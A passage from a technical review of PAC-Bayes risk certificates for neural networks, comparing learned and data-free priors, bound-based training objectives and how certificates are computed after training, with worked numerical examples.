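| 50% | 0.127 | 0.291 | 0.037 | 0.023 |
| 75% | 0.144 | 0.305 | 0.035 | 0.027 |
| 90% | 0.182 | 0.345 | 0.037 | 0.031 |

Training the prior on the first 10% of the data brings most of the improvement in the certificate. The best share is between 50% and 75%, and on the two smallest datasets a 90% share makes the certificate substantially worse. The predictors did not get worse on those datasets. On Spambase, a spam-filtering task, the test error was 0.065 with a 50% share and 0.062 with a 90% share. But the 90% share left only 368 examples for computing the certificate, compared with 1,840 at 50%. Even with zero divergence between the posterior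 and the prior, the logarithmic term is then 0.020 nats per example, compared with 0.004 at 50%.

Dziugaite and colleagues found a higher optimum. They minimised a bound for four networks on three image datasets, and both the test errors and the certificates kept falling until the prior had about 90% of the data. The results are compatible, because those datasets have 50,000 or 60,000 training images, and a tenth of them is still 5,000 or more. The number of examples left for the certificate seems a better guide than the percentage. (Anyone who tries all six shares in the table and keeps the lowest certificate should allow for the choice. A union bound over six costs 1.8 nats.)

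How well the prior is trained also matters, because it can overfit its share of the data. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues set aside 5% of that share to monitor the prior during training and kept the version that did best on that 5%. This lowered the certificate on four of the six datasets, for example from 0.140 to 0.127 on Spambase and from 0.318 to 0.291 on Bioresponse. The posterior could still train on the examples set aside.

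With a learned prior, the number of weights has little effect on the certificate. On Spambase, a network with 1,404 parameters had a certificate of 0.130, and one with 1.5 million had 0.120. The divergence adds up over all the weights, but it stays small if each weight hardly moves from its prior value.

### Is this just a train/test split?

García-Pérez and colleagues leave learned priors out of their study. They argue that on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10, the posterior diverges negligibly from the learned prior and performs no better, so the method amounts to a train/test split with PAC-Bayes machinery added.

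In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained networks with 9, 13 and 15 layers on CIFAR-10. The table shows their results for two of their training objectives, with half the data used to learn the prior. The *f*_classic objective kept the posterior close to the prior, while *f*_lambda let it move further.

| Layers | Objective | Divergence per example, in nats | Prior's test error | Posterior's test error | Certificate |
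|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | *f*_classic | 0.0035 | 0.252 | 0.254 | 0.290 |
| 9 | *f*_lambda | 0.0611 | 0.252 | 0.231 | 0.373 |
| 13 | *f*_classic | 0.0009 | 0.191 | 0.188 | 0.213 |
| 13 | *f*_lambda | 0.0272 | 0.191 | 0.174 | 0.274 |
| 15 | *f*_classic | 0.0007 | 0.169 | 0.169 | 0.195 |
| 15 | *f*_lambda | 0.0304 | 0.169 | 0.162 | 0.271 |

The objection is essentially right for *f*_classic, which gave the lowest certificates, because the posterior barely moved from the prior and its test error barely changed. It is too strong for *f*_lambda, whose posterior improved on the prior by 0.7 to 2.1 percentage points. But the *f*_lambda certificates were 6 to 8 points higher, so a user who wants the lowest certificate would choose the *f*_classic posterior.

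The printed certificates also look too low. When the prior takes 70% of the data, 15,000 images remain for the certificate. The 15-layer network trained with *f*_classic has an empirical risk of 0.155 and a divergence of 0.0003 nats per image, for which the formula gives 0.171, but the published value is 0.167. The published values fit a calculation that divides by all 50,000 images. If the printed divergences come from the same division, the correct *f*_classic certificate is 0.176, and the 15-layer *f*_lambda certificate in the table should be about 0.32 instead of 0.271. Moving away from the prior would then raise the certificate even more than the table shows.

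The 25,000 certification images were not used to train the prior, so they can serve as a test set for it. If the 15-layer prior has the same error rate on them as on the official test images, an ordinary test-set bound gives it a certificate of about 0.175. That is lower than any certificate in the table, and it applies to a single fixed network with the same test error as the *f*_classic posterior.

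The results on the six smaller datasets were similar. With half the data used to build the prior and the extra monitoring step, the posterior moved less than one nat from the prior on all six, and its test error improved by 0.002 or less on five of them.

Dziugaite and colleagues reply that the posterior can depend on the entire sample, which a test-set bound rules out. They also wanted to explain why trained networks generalise, whereas a test-set bound only shows that a network does. The first point matters more to someone who needs a certificate, and the CIFAR-10 results indicate how much the second half of the data can help. Ordinary training on nearly all the data gave test errors of 0.195, 0.157 and 0.141 for the three networks, 3 to 6 percentage points lower than the priors' errors. The *f*_lambda posteriors achieved between a quarter and a half of that improvement, and the *f*_classic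 posteriors achieved almost none. In these experiments, the penalty for diverging from the prior left the posteriors little room to benefit from the extra data.

García-Pérez and colleagues returned to using data-free priors and obtained non-vacuous certificates on CIFAR-10 with them. All the learning then happens in the posterior, so the method is clearly not a train/test split.

### A private prior trained on all the data

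To avoid wasting data on a split, one could train the prior on all of the data and correct the bound for the reuse. Dziugaite and Roy proposed this in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018). Differential privacy limits how much any one example can influence the output of a randomised procedure. The procedure is ε-differentially private if replacing one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. A prior trained this way depends so little on each example that it behaves almost as if it depended only on the data distribution.

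For a private prior and a loss of 0 or 1, *Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound* (2017) gives the bound as

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat L(Q)\|L(Q)\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n)+2\max\{\ln(3/\delta),\,n\varepsilon^2\}}{n}$$

The last term in the numerator replaces the usual ln(1/δ), which is 3 nats at 95% confidence. With 50,000 examples, the new term is 10 nats for ε = 0.01 and 1,000 nats for ε = 0.1. At 1,000 nats, or 0.02 per example, the certificate cannot fall below about 2%. With ε = 1 the term is 2 nats per example and the certificate is useless. The prior must therefore be learned from the data while depending very weakly on each example.

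The proof that the prior was private was incomplete. Dziugaite and Roy trained the prior by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a form of gradient descent with added random noise. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues point out that the privacy argument applies to the distribution this procedure approaches in the limit, and that there was no guarantee for a run of finite length. The certificate is therefore conditional on the ε in the formula being correct for the prior actually used, which nobody has shown. The certificates were also loose. The best on handwritten digits was 0.21, whereas a prior trained on half the data gave 0.03 with the same network architecture.

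### Updating the prior in stages

*Recursive PAC-Bayes* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the data split but recovers some of the evidence about the prior's risk that an ordinary split-data certificate discards. The ordinary bound has no term for the number of examples that trained the prior. It is computed the same way whether there were ten or ten thousand, although ten thousand examples give much more evidence about the prior's risk.

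Their method rests on an identity. For any number γ,

$$L(Q)=\big[L(Q)-\gamma L(P)\big]+\gamma L(P)$$

The last term contains the risk of the prior when it is used as a randomised predictor. This prior is a posterior relative to an earlier, data-free prior, so an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound applies to it. That bound may use all the data, including the part that trained the prior. The bracket is the posterior's excess loss over a scaled-down version of the prior's loss, and a second bound on it is computed from only the data that did not train the prior.

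Suppose the first bound limits the prior's risk to 0.10, γ is 0.5, and the second bound limits the bracket to 0.03. The certificate for the posterior is then 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.08.

The step can be repeated because the prior's risk can be broken up in the same way. The stages for data split into three parts, A, B and C, are as follows.

| Predictor | Trained on | Its prior | Data used in its bound |
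|---|---|---|---|
| first | A | data-free | A, B and C |
| second | A and B | the first predictor | B and C |
| final posterior | A, B and C | the second predictor | C |

The first row gives a bound on the first predictor's risk. Multiplying this bound by γ and adding the bound on the second predictor's excess loss gives a bound on the second predictor's risk. Repeating this step gives the final certificate. Each part of the data helps train a predictor and is also used in the bounds on that predictor and every earlier one. The three bounds must share the failure probability δ.

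The excess loss is often easier to bound than the loss. If the two predictors tend to fail on the same examples, their errors partly cancel and the excess loss varies little. The PAC-Bayes-kl bound cannot exploit this low variance, so Wu and colleagues use a different bound. With γ = 0.5, the excess loss on one example can be −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. They measure how often it is at least 0, at least 0.5 and at least 1, apply a kl bound to each frequency, and combine the three bounds, weighting each by the 0.5 step between successive values.

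The method significantly outperformed earlier ones in the paper's experiments. γ may differ between stages, but for the bound to be valid, its value at each stage must not depend on the data used to bound that stage's excess loss. The last excess loss is still bounded using only part C, so C cannot be too small.

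## Training a predictor on the bound

Once the prior is chosen, getting a low certificate requires searching for the posterior with the lowest bound. For a neural network, this is usually done by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers an objective. The PAC-Bayes-kl bound cannot serve as that objective directly, because its empirical risk is an average over infinitely many settings of the weights and the error rate has no useful slope.

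### Gradients through sampled weights

An ordinary network has one adjustable number per weight. A Gaussian posterior has two, a mean *m*ᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ. The divergence from a Gaussian prior has an explicit formula, so its slope is easy to compute. Nobody can compute the average over all the weights exactly, so training replaces it with a single random draw at each step:

$$w_i=m_i+\sigma_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

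Here εᵢ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. Suppose a weight has a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the draw is 1.2. The network then runs with a weight of 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.2 = 0.26. If backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing slopes in a network, gives a slope of 0.5 for the loss with respect to this weight, the slope is also 0.5 with respect to the mean and 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 with respect to the standard deviation. Gradient descent therefore lowers both a little.

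Averaged over many draws, the slope of the loss with respect to a weight's standard deviation measures how much extra noise in that weight raises the loss. Training therefore shrinks the noise where the predictions are sensitive to it. The divergence term pulls the means and standard deviations back towards those of the prior. Blundell and colleagues used this sampling method for Bayesian neural networks in 2015. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues adopted it and note that each step takes at most about twice as much computation as ordinary backpropagation.

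### A smooth loss in place of the error rate

A tiny change to the weights almost never changes which answers are wrong, so the error rate is flat almost everywhere and gradient descent gets no direction from it. Training uses a surrogate loss instead, usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, while the theorem needs a loss between 0 and 1. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues therefore put a floor under the probability and rescale:

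$$\ell=\frac{-\ln\max(\pi,\,p_{\min})}{\ln(1/p_{\min})}$$

Here π is the probability of the correct label and *p*_min is the floor, which they set at 0.00001. A correct label with probability 0.9 gives a loss of 0.009, one with probability 0.5 gives 0.060, and one at or below the floor gives 1.

A PAC-Bayes bound on this loss is valid, but it is not a bound on the error rate. A misclassified example has a probability of at most 0.5 on the correct label, so its loss is at least 0.060 and the error rate can be up to 16.6 times the surrogate risk. A limit of 0.20 on the surrogate risk therefore guarantees nothing about the error rate. To bound the error rate, one trains on the surrogate, keeps the resulting posterior, and computes a separate certificate from its errors.

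It is easy to confuse the minimum of the training objective with a certificate for the error rate. In *PAC-Bayes with Backprop*, Rivasplata, Tankasali and Szepesvari (2019) reported a "risk upper bound" of 0.023 and a test error of 0.014 on the MNIST handwritten digits, using a data-free prior. The 0.023 appears to be the minimum of the cross-entropy objective. When Rivasplata and Szepesvari later worked with Pérez-Ortiz on a similar network, the lowest certificate for its error rate was 0.3155.

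### Formulas to minimise

Here *p* is the empirical loss and *k* is the budget per example, which is the right-hand side of the PAC-Bayes-kl bound. The kl inverse gives the tightest limit on the true loss, but most researchers have minimised a looser expression that has a simple formula.

The oldest relaxation of the bound kl(*p*‖*q*) ≤ *k* is the square-root bound, *q* ≤ *p* + √(*k*/2), where *p* is the empirical risk and *q* is the true risk. It follows from Pinsker's inequality, kl(*p*‖*q*) ≥ 2(*q* − *p*)², and Dziugaite and Roy used it as their training objective.

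A refined version of Pinsker's inequality has (*q* − *p*)²/(2*q*) on the right, which is larger whenever *q* is below 1/4. It leads to

$$q-p\le\sqrt{2qk}$$

with the unknown risk *q* on both sides. Rivasplata and colleagues solved this as a quadratic equation in √*q* and obtained the quadratic form:

$$q\le\left(\sqrt{p+k/2}+\sqrt{k/2}\right)^2$$

Three years earlier, Thiemann, Igel and colleagues (2016), in *A Strongly Quasiconvex PAC-Bayesian Bound*, had removed the square root in another way. For any positive λ, √(*xy*) is at most (λ*x* + *y*/λ)/2. Applying this to the right-hand side and collecting the terms in *q* gives the lambda form:

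$$q\le\frac{p}{1-\lambda/2}+\frac{k}{\lambda(1-\lambda/2)}$$

It holds for every λ between 0 and 2 at once, so one can tune λ on the certification data without paying for it. (Some other bounds with a free parameter, including a well-known one by Catoni, hold only for a value fixed in advance.) For a given posterior the best value is

$$\lambda=\frac{2}{\sqrt{2p/k+1}+1}$$

Alternating minimisation improves the posterior with λ fixed, then updates λ with the posterior fixed, and repeats. A step carried out exactly cannot raise the bound. Thiemann and colleagues tested the method on collections of support vector machines, each trained on a small subsample of the data. Weighting these weak classifiers by minimising the bound gave about the same accuracy as a single strong one tuned by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest.

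With λ fixed, the lambda form is convex in an unrestricted posterior, so that step has no poor local minima. It is not jointly convex in the posterior and λ, but Thiemann and colleagues give conditions under which alternating between the two still finds the global minimum. These guarantees do not carry over to neural networks, because restricting the posterior to Gaussians can break the convexity. The lambda form is still useful there for its stability. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) uses it to train decision-making policies, then evaluates the original bound at the trained posterior.

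When λ is at its best value, the lambda form and the quadratic form of the bound have the same value and the same gradient. They give different results in practice only because training updates λ gradually, so λ lags behind its best value.

García-Pérez and colleagues added two closed forms in 2025. One inserts a factor of 1 − *p* into the refined inequality, which makes it tighter than the quadratic form everywhere:

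$$q\le\left(\sqrt{p+\frac{k(1-p)}{2}}+\sqrt{\frac{k(1-p)}{2}}\right)^2$$

The other, which they call the refined Tolstikhin-Seldin bound, is also tighter than the quadratic form and does best when the error and the budget are both small:

$$q\le p+k+\sqrt{2pk}$$

One can also skip the approximations. The kl inverse has no simple formula, but its slopes do. Differentiating the equation kl(*p*‖*q*) = *k* gives

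$$\nabla q=\xi\left[\left(\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}-\ln\frac pq\right)\nabla p+\nabla k\right],\qquad \xi=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-q}-\frac pq\right)^{-1}$$

At each step, a computer finds *q* numerically and inserts it into this expression. García-Pérez and colleagues trace the idea to a 2009 paper by Germain and colleagues. Clerico, Deligiannidis and Doucet had already trained networks this way in *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes*, although García-Pérez and colleagues write that recent work seems to have missed the idea. A slope estimated from a single random draw is unbiased when the objective is linear in the empirical loss, as the square-root and lambda forms are, but it can be biased for the kl inverse, which is curved. Clerico and colleagues checked this for a network with a data-free prior. The slope of the kl inverse varied by only about 2% either way over the range where the draws fell, so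 the bias should be small.

### The balance between fit and divergence

Each of these objectives has a gradient of the form *a*∇*p* + *b*∇*k*. Doubling both *a* and *b* only lengthens the steps, so where training ends up depends on the ratio *b*/*a*, the weight on the divergence relative to the weight on the fit. The table compares the objectives at a loss of 0.05 and a budget of 0.05 nats per example, values typical of a small network on MNIST.

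| Objective | Limit | Relative weight on divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Square root | 0.208 | 1.58 |
| Quadratic, or lambda at its best λ | 0.187 | 1.37 |
| Quadratic with the 1 − *p* factor | 0.181 | 1.41 |
| Refined Tolstikhin-Seldin | 0.171 | 1.00 |
| kl inverse | 0.149 | 0.83 |

With the square-root form, increasing the KL divergence by 0.01 nats per example improves the objective only if it lowers the loss by more than 0.0158. With the kl inverse, a reduction of 0.0083 is enough. The square-root form therefore keeps the posterior too close to the prior. García-Pérez and colleagues argue that a good approximation helps for this reason, and that the objective's exact value during training is irrelevant because one computes the certificate from the kl inverse afterwards. The third row fits their argument, because its formula gives a tighter bound than the plain quadratic form but a slightly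 worse balance between loss and KL divergence.

The surrogate loss distorts the balance even more. In García-Pérez and colleagues' MNIST runs, the error rate was about 3.5 times the bounded cross-entropy, so a cross-entropy of 0.05 corresponds to an error rate of 0.175. If the aim is a low certificate for errors, the right weight on the divergence is then 1.30 per unit of error, or 0.37 per unit of cross-entropy. Even exact differentiation of the kl inverse gives the divergence more than twice this weight, and the square-root form gives it four times this weight.

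A common remedy is to multiply the KL term by a factor η during training. In the example, η = 0.27 would correct the quadratic form and η = 0.45 would correct the kl inverse. Researchers usually find η by trial and error. García-Pérez and colleagues show that for any good posterior, some η gives the objective a slope of zero at that posterior, whichever formula one starts from. They also propose estimating the correction during training. Their method keeps running averages of the error rate and the cross-entropy, and uses the ratio of the two to convert one slope into the other.

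One can scale the KL term in the training objective because the bound holds however one finds the posterior. The scaled objective is no longer an upper bound, however, so the certificate must use the full divergence. In one run with a heavily reduced KL term, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues got an empirical error of 0.033, a divergence of 0.217 nats per image and a certificate of 0.282. Using the scaled divergence in the certificate would have given a figure of about 0.04, which no theorem supports.

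### Dziugaite and Roy's binary digits

Dziugaite and Roy turned MNIST into a two-class problem, digits 0 to 4 against 5 to 9. They trained each network in the ordinary way for 20 passes through the data. They used the resulting weights as the starting means of the posterior, and the absolute value of each weight as its starting variance. They then minimised the square-root form of the bound for 200,000 steps, using a logistic loss as the surrogate.

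They did this for six networks with between 326,000 and 2.4 million parameters. The certificates ranged from 0.161 to 0.223, and the randomised predictors' test errors ranged from 0.032 to 0.035. The largest network had seven times as many parameters as the smallest, but its certificate was only about 30% higher. Widening the posterior lowered the divergence and raised training error modestly, from at most 0.002 for the ordinary networks to just under 0.03 for the randomised predictors.

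The run on random labels, which ended in a vacuous bound, also shows how far from the minimum gradient descent can stop. The prior itself would have been a much better posterior. Its divergence is zero and it errs on about half of the examples, so its bound would have been about 0.52. Dziugaite and Roy started from the network that had memorised the labels and ran 500,000 steps, but the training error rose only to 0.112 and the divergence stayed far too large for a useful bound. They remark that the error should ideally have risen to nearly 50% while the divergence fell to near zero. A high certificate may therefore result from a poor search as well as from a poor predictor.

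### Ten digits and several objectives

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used the full ten-class problem and compared objectives under the same conditions. The table shows their results for a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 600 units and a data-free prior. The last row gives results for the objective of Blundell and colleagues, which is the empirical loss plus a factor (here 0.1) times the divergence per example.

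| Objective | Divergence per image, in nats | Empirical error | Test error | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 0.081 | 0.153 | 0.141 | 0.330 |
| Quadratic | 0.138 | 0.095 | 0.092 | 0.316 |
| Lambda | 0.186 | 0.074 | 0.073 | 0.328 |
| Blundell and colleagues | 0.686 | 0.024 | 0.029 | 0.552 |

Putting less weight on the divergence in the objective moves the posterior further from the prior and lowers its test error. The certificate, however, is lowest at an intermediate weight.

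A convolutional network did better throughout, with a certificate of 0.217 and a test error of 0.051 for the quadratic form. Multiplying the KL term by a small factor (given as 0.001 in one place in the paper and 0.0001 in another) cut the test error to 0.031 but raised the certificate to 0.282. Learning the prior on half of the data lowered the convolutional network's certificate to 0.0155. That figure, like the CIFAR-10 certificates from the same study, seems to have been calculated by dividing by the number of all training images instead of the number in the half left for certification. The correct value is probably between 0.016 and 0.017.

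Their training code is still in use. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) uses it to build randomised networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, starting from networks pretrained on part of the data to keep the divergence small.

*Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* used almost the same convolutional network and separates the effects of the objective and the surrogate. With the bounded cross-entropy and a data-free prior, the best certificates were 0.192 for the square-root form, 0.161 for lambda, 0.159 for the quadratic form and 0.150 for the kl inverse. Clerico and his co-authors then trained without the surrogate. If the last layer's weights are Gaussian, the network's outputs are also Gaussian for any fixed draw of the earlier layers. The probability of a wrong answer is then a smooth function of the last layer's means and variances, so gradient descent can lower it directly. This brought the certificates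 for the four objectives down to between 0.135 and 0.145, which made the choice of objective matter much less.

### Data-free priors in 2025

García-Pérez and colleagues trained the same fully connected network, again with data-free priors, on three objectives: plain cross-entropy, one with their running correction for the error rate, and one with both that correction and a tuned KL weight. The table gives the certificates for the error rate on MNIST in that order.

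| Objective | Cross-entropy | Corrected for errors | With tuned KL weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.425 | 0.345 | 0.315 |
| Refined Tolstikhin-Seldin | 0.335 | 0.329 | 0.315 |
| kl inverse | 0.356 | 0.325 | 0.315 |

The differences between the formulas disappear as the balance improves, as the gradient argument predicts. In the first column, the refined Tolstikhin-Seldin form beats the kl inverse, which is puzzling because it only approximates the kl inverse. García-Pérez and colleagues explain that the refined form gives the divergence less weight than the kl inverse does, which offsets the surrogate's distortion. But at the loss and divergence they report for that run, the relative weights are about 0.90 for the refined form and 0.74 for the kl inverse, so their explanation seems to reverse the order. The result may instead be due to the two runs using priors of different widths.

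The improvement from 0.425 to 0.315 also looks larger than it is, because Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had already reached 0.316 with the quadratic form, without any correction, on what appears to be the same network. They selected their settings by the certificate for errors. García-Pérez and colleagues seem to have selected theirs by the certificate for cross-entropy, since the 0.425 run has the better one, 0.171 against 0.203. The new methods make a good certificate easier to find, but they did not noticeably lower it on this network.

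The kl inverse mattered more on CIFAR-10, where random guessing among the ten classes has a 90% error rate. García-Pérez and colleagues used small convolutional networks and corrected all three objectives for the error rate. The table shows certificates averaged over ten random starts.

| Network | Quadratic | Refined Tolstikhin-Seldin | kl inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, 9,946 parameters | 0.841 | 0.745 | 0.738 |
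| 4 layers, 315,722 parameters | 0.823 | 0.773 | 0.758 |
| 5 layers, 12,266 parameters | above 0.9 | above 0.9 | 0.756 |

On the five-layer network, minimising either of the two approximations left the posterior at the prior, while minimising the kl inverse gave a predictor that was better than guessing. Its error was guaranteed to be at most 74%, which is non-vacuous but too weak to justify deploying it, and its empirical error was close to 59%. Larger networks gave vacuous bounds with every objective.

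The paper's abstract calls these the first non-vacuous generalisation bounds for neural networks on CIFAR-10. That claim is too broad. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had already obtained far lower bounds with learned priors, even after correction, and *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* had reached 0.160 with a prior trained on 70% of the data. In 2019 Zhou and colleagues used compression to obtain non-vacuous bounds for pruned networks on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. At most, the claim holds for uncompressed networks with data-free priors.

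### Paying for tuning

All of these researchers tried many settings and reported the best or nearly the best certificates. Whether that needs a correction depends on what the settings affect. The learning rate, the number of steps, the objective, the floor on the probabilities and the KL weight affect only the final posterior. With the prior fixed, the theorem already covers that posterior, so choosing these settings by the certificate needs no correction, provided one estimates the chosen posterior's empirical risk afresh. Choosing the prior's width by the certificate does need a correction, because each width is a different prior.

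Dziugaite and Roy accounted for this choice with their union bound over variances. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tried seven widths without a correction, which they acknowledge in a footnote, arguing that it would be negligible even for 42 million combinations of settings. This is right for their data-free priors, where correcting for seven widths adds 1.9 nats, or 0.00003 per image. García-Pérez and colleagues explored widths between 0.02 and 0.08, but their certificate formula has no term for the choice. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* also omits the term. Correcting for even 100 widths would raise their MNIST certificates by only about 0.0001.

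The penalty for choosing among priors matters more when the certificate is very low. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' learned priors also depended on a dropout rate (the share of units that training switches off at random), a learning rate and a momentum setting, which makes up to 210 priors. Accounting for all of them would add 5.3 nats, spread over 30,000 images, and raise the convolutional network's certificate by a little under 0.001. With 42 million priors, the increase would be about 0.002, which is more than a tenth of the certificate.

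## Computing the certificate after training

The final value of the training objective is usually not the number to report. The objective measures a surrogate loss, and a small upper bound on that loss does not guarantee a small upper bound on the error rate. For the fully connected MNIST network with a data-free prior, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues got the lowest cross-entropy certificate, 0.175, from the square-root objective. The quadratic objective gave a higher cross-entropy certificate, 0.203, but a better certificate for the error rate.

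The objective is also usually one of the loosened formulas, so its value is higher than necessary. It is noisy too, because each training step uses a single draw of the weights and a small batch of examples. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used batches of 250 images. If a predictor errs on 2% of images, its error rate on 250 random images has a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points, so the lowest value in a training log is probably low partly because that batch happened to be easy.

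### The procedure

Langford and Caruana devised the procedure for computing a certificate after training, and later researchers have changed it very little.

1. Freeze the posterior *Q*. If training treated the prior's variance as a continuous number, round it to the grid fixed in advance.
2. Compute KL(*Q*‖*P*) in full, even if training scaled it down, and add any charge for choosing the prior from a grid.
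3. Draw *m* new settings of the weights from *Q*, test them on the certification set, and average their error rates. Call the average *L̂*ₘ.
4. Correct this average for sampling error, using a second failure probability δ′:
$$p^{+}=\mathrm{kl}^{-1}\!\left(\hat L_m,\;\frac{\ln(2/\delta')}{m}\right)$$
5. Add up the failure probabilities. The confidence level is 1 − δ − δ′.
6. Compute the certificate by inverting the kl numerically:
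$$L(Q)\;\le\;\mathrm{kl}^{-1}\!\left(p^{+},\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

Step 4 is there because the draws only estimate the empirical risk, in the same way that test examples only estimate a risk. The correction has no divergence term, because the analyst fixes *Q* before making the draws. The kl inverse increases with its first argument, so replacing the unknown empirical risk with an upper limit on it can only raise the certificate. (The 2 in ln(2/δ′) pays for a limit in both directions. *Certifying Whether to Adapt* (2026) uses ln(1/δ′), which is enough for an upper limit alone.)

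The PAC-Bayes bound holds for every posterior *Q* at once, but the sampling correction holds for only one. If an analyst trains 50 posteriors, samples an error rate for each, and keeps the one with the lowest certificate, that posterior may have been chosen because the weights drawn from it happened to have low error. The bound doesn't correct for this, even though it covers every *Q*. The analyst can fix the problem by drawing new weights from the chosen posterior, which takes more computing time but no more data.

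The certification set is misleading with probability at most δ, and the weight draws are misleading with probability at most δ′. Dziugaite and Roy set δ to 0.025 and δ′ to 0.01, as do Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, so their certificates hold with confidence 0.965. García-Pérez and colleagues say they follow the same sampling procedure but give their confidence as 0.975, which does not account for δ′. A fair comparison with another method has to use the total failure probability, δ + δ′. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021) did this in *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks*, where they computed test-set bounds with a failure probability of 0.035.

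If a paper gives one certificate for cross-entropy and another for the error rate, each with a 3.5% chance of failing, then both hold with a confidence of only 0.93.

The procedure also works for losses that do not lie between 0 and 1, provided their upper and lower limits are known. *Bound to Disagree* gives this version, which rescales the loss to run from 0 to 1, applies both inversions, and scales the result back.

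### A worked example

Suppose an analyst trains a prior on one set of labelled images and keeps another *n* = 30,000 images as the certification set. After training, the posterior's divergence from the prior is 300 nats. The analyst draws weights from the posterior 150,000 times, finds an average error rate of 0.020 on the certification set, and chooses δ = 0.025 and δ′ = 0.01. These numbers are invented but realistic for a small image classifier with a learned prior.

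The budget for the sampling correction is

$$\frac{\ln(2/0.01)}{150{,}000}=\frac{5.30}{150{,}000}=0.0000353$$

and the kl inverse of 0.020 with this budget is 0.0212. The main budget is

$$\frac{300+\ln\!\big(2\sqrt{30{,}000}/0.025\big)}{30{,}000}=\frac{300+9.54}{30{,}000}=0.01032$$

nats per example. The certificate is the kl inverse of 0.0212 with a budget of 0.01032, which is 0.0488. To check it, put the two rates back into the binary divergence:

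$$0.0212\,\ln\frac{0.0212}{0.0488}+0.9788\,\ln\frac{0.9788}{0.9512}=-0.01768+0.02800=0.01032$$

So the analyst can state with 96.5% confidence that the randomised predictor errs on at most 4.9% of new images.

The simplest way to find 0.0488 is bisection. The answer lies between 0.0212 and 1, and the divergence from 0.0212 increases throughout that range. Each step computes the divergence at the midpoint, then keeps the lower half of the range if the divergence exceeds the budget and the upper half if it doesn't. Twenty steps narrow the range to less than a millionth. The upper end of the final range is the safe value to report.

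Newton's method needs fewer steps. With *p* for the corrected error rate, *k* for the main budget and *q* for the current guess, each step computes

$$q_{\text{new}}=q-\frac{\mathrm{kl}(p\|q)-k}{\dfrac{1-p}{1-q}-\dfrac pq}$$

Dziugaite and Roy start from the square-root limit and take five steps. Here the guesses run 0.0930, 0.0543, 0.0490, 0.0488, and then stop changing to four decimal places. The divergence curves upwards in *q*, so a guess that starts above the answer never drops below it, and stopping early gives a certificate that is slightly too high but still valid. The formula in Dziugaite and Roy's appendix has a misprint in the numerator, which evaluates the divergence at the budget instead of at the current guess. In this example, that would push the guesses up, away from the answer.

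If there are no errors, no search is needed because the kl inverse is exactly 1 − e^(−*k*), as Li and Long note. This value is very close to the budget.

The loosened formulas give higher limits for the same predictor and the same data.

| Formula | Certificate |
|---|---|
| kl inverse | 0.049 |
| Quadratic | 0.055 |
| Square root | 0.093 |

All three are valid at the same confidence level. The square-root figure is almost twice the best one, and reporting it saves only a fraction of a second of computing.

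Other bounds sometimes give a lower limit than the kl inverse. Lamb and colleagues compared six bounds on their language-model judges, and a generalised version of Catoni's bound gave the tightest certificates on average, ahead of the PAC-Bayes-kl form. An analyst who wants to use whichever of two such bounds comes out lower has to split δ between them, unless one is a loosened form of the other.

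### How many weight draws

Dziugaite and Roy used 150,000 draws, and most later work copied the number. Testing every draw on all 30,000 images in the example would take 4.5 billion classifications. Training for 100 passes over 60,000 images takes 6 million classifications, so the certificate would take 750 times as many, though without the gradient calculations that training requires.

Langford and Caruana's version needs much less computation. Each draw applies a new setting of the weights to one randomly chosen training example, so 150,000 draws need only 150,000 classifications. The correction in step 4 is the same, because it depends only on the number of independent draws and on each result lying between 0 and 1. The average is noisier than if every draw were tested on every image, but its standard deviation in the example is below 0.0004. A compromise is to test each draw on its own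 random batch, which reduces the noise and suits graphics processors better.

It is a mistake to take the opposite shortcut of drawing only five networks and testing each on all 30,000 images. This also makes 150,000 classifications, but *Certifying Whether to Adapt* points out that each reused network counts only once. With *m* = 5, the corrected error rate is 0.69 instead of 0.0212. The tests provide a lot of information about those five networks but very little about the rest of *Q*.

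This table shows how the certificate in the example depends on the number of draws, if the sampled error rate stays at 0.020.

| Weight draws | Corrected error rate | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.020 | 0.048 |
| 150,000 | 0.021 | 0.049 |
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 0.054 |
| 1,000 | 0.038 | 0.072 |
| 100 | 0.102 | 0.151 |
| 10 | 0.465 | 0.537 |

The certificate would be 0.047 if the empirical risk were known to be exactly 0.020, so using more than 150,000 draws would improve it little. For a first estimate, 10,000 may be enough. With 150,000 draws, reducing δ′ from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the certificate only from 0.0488 to 0.0494 and increases the confidence from 96.5% to almost 97.5%.

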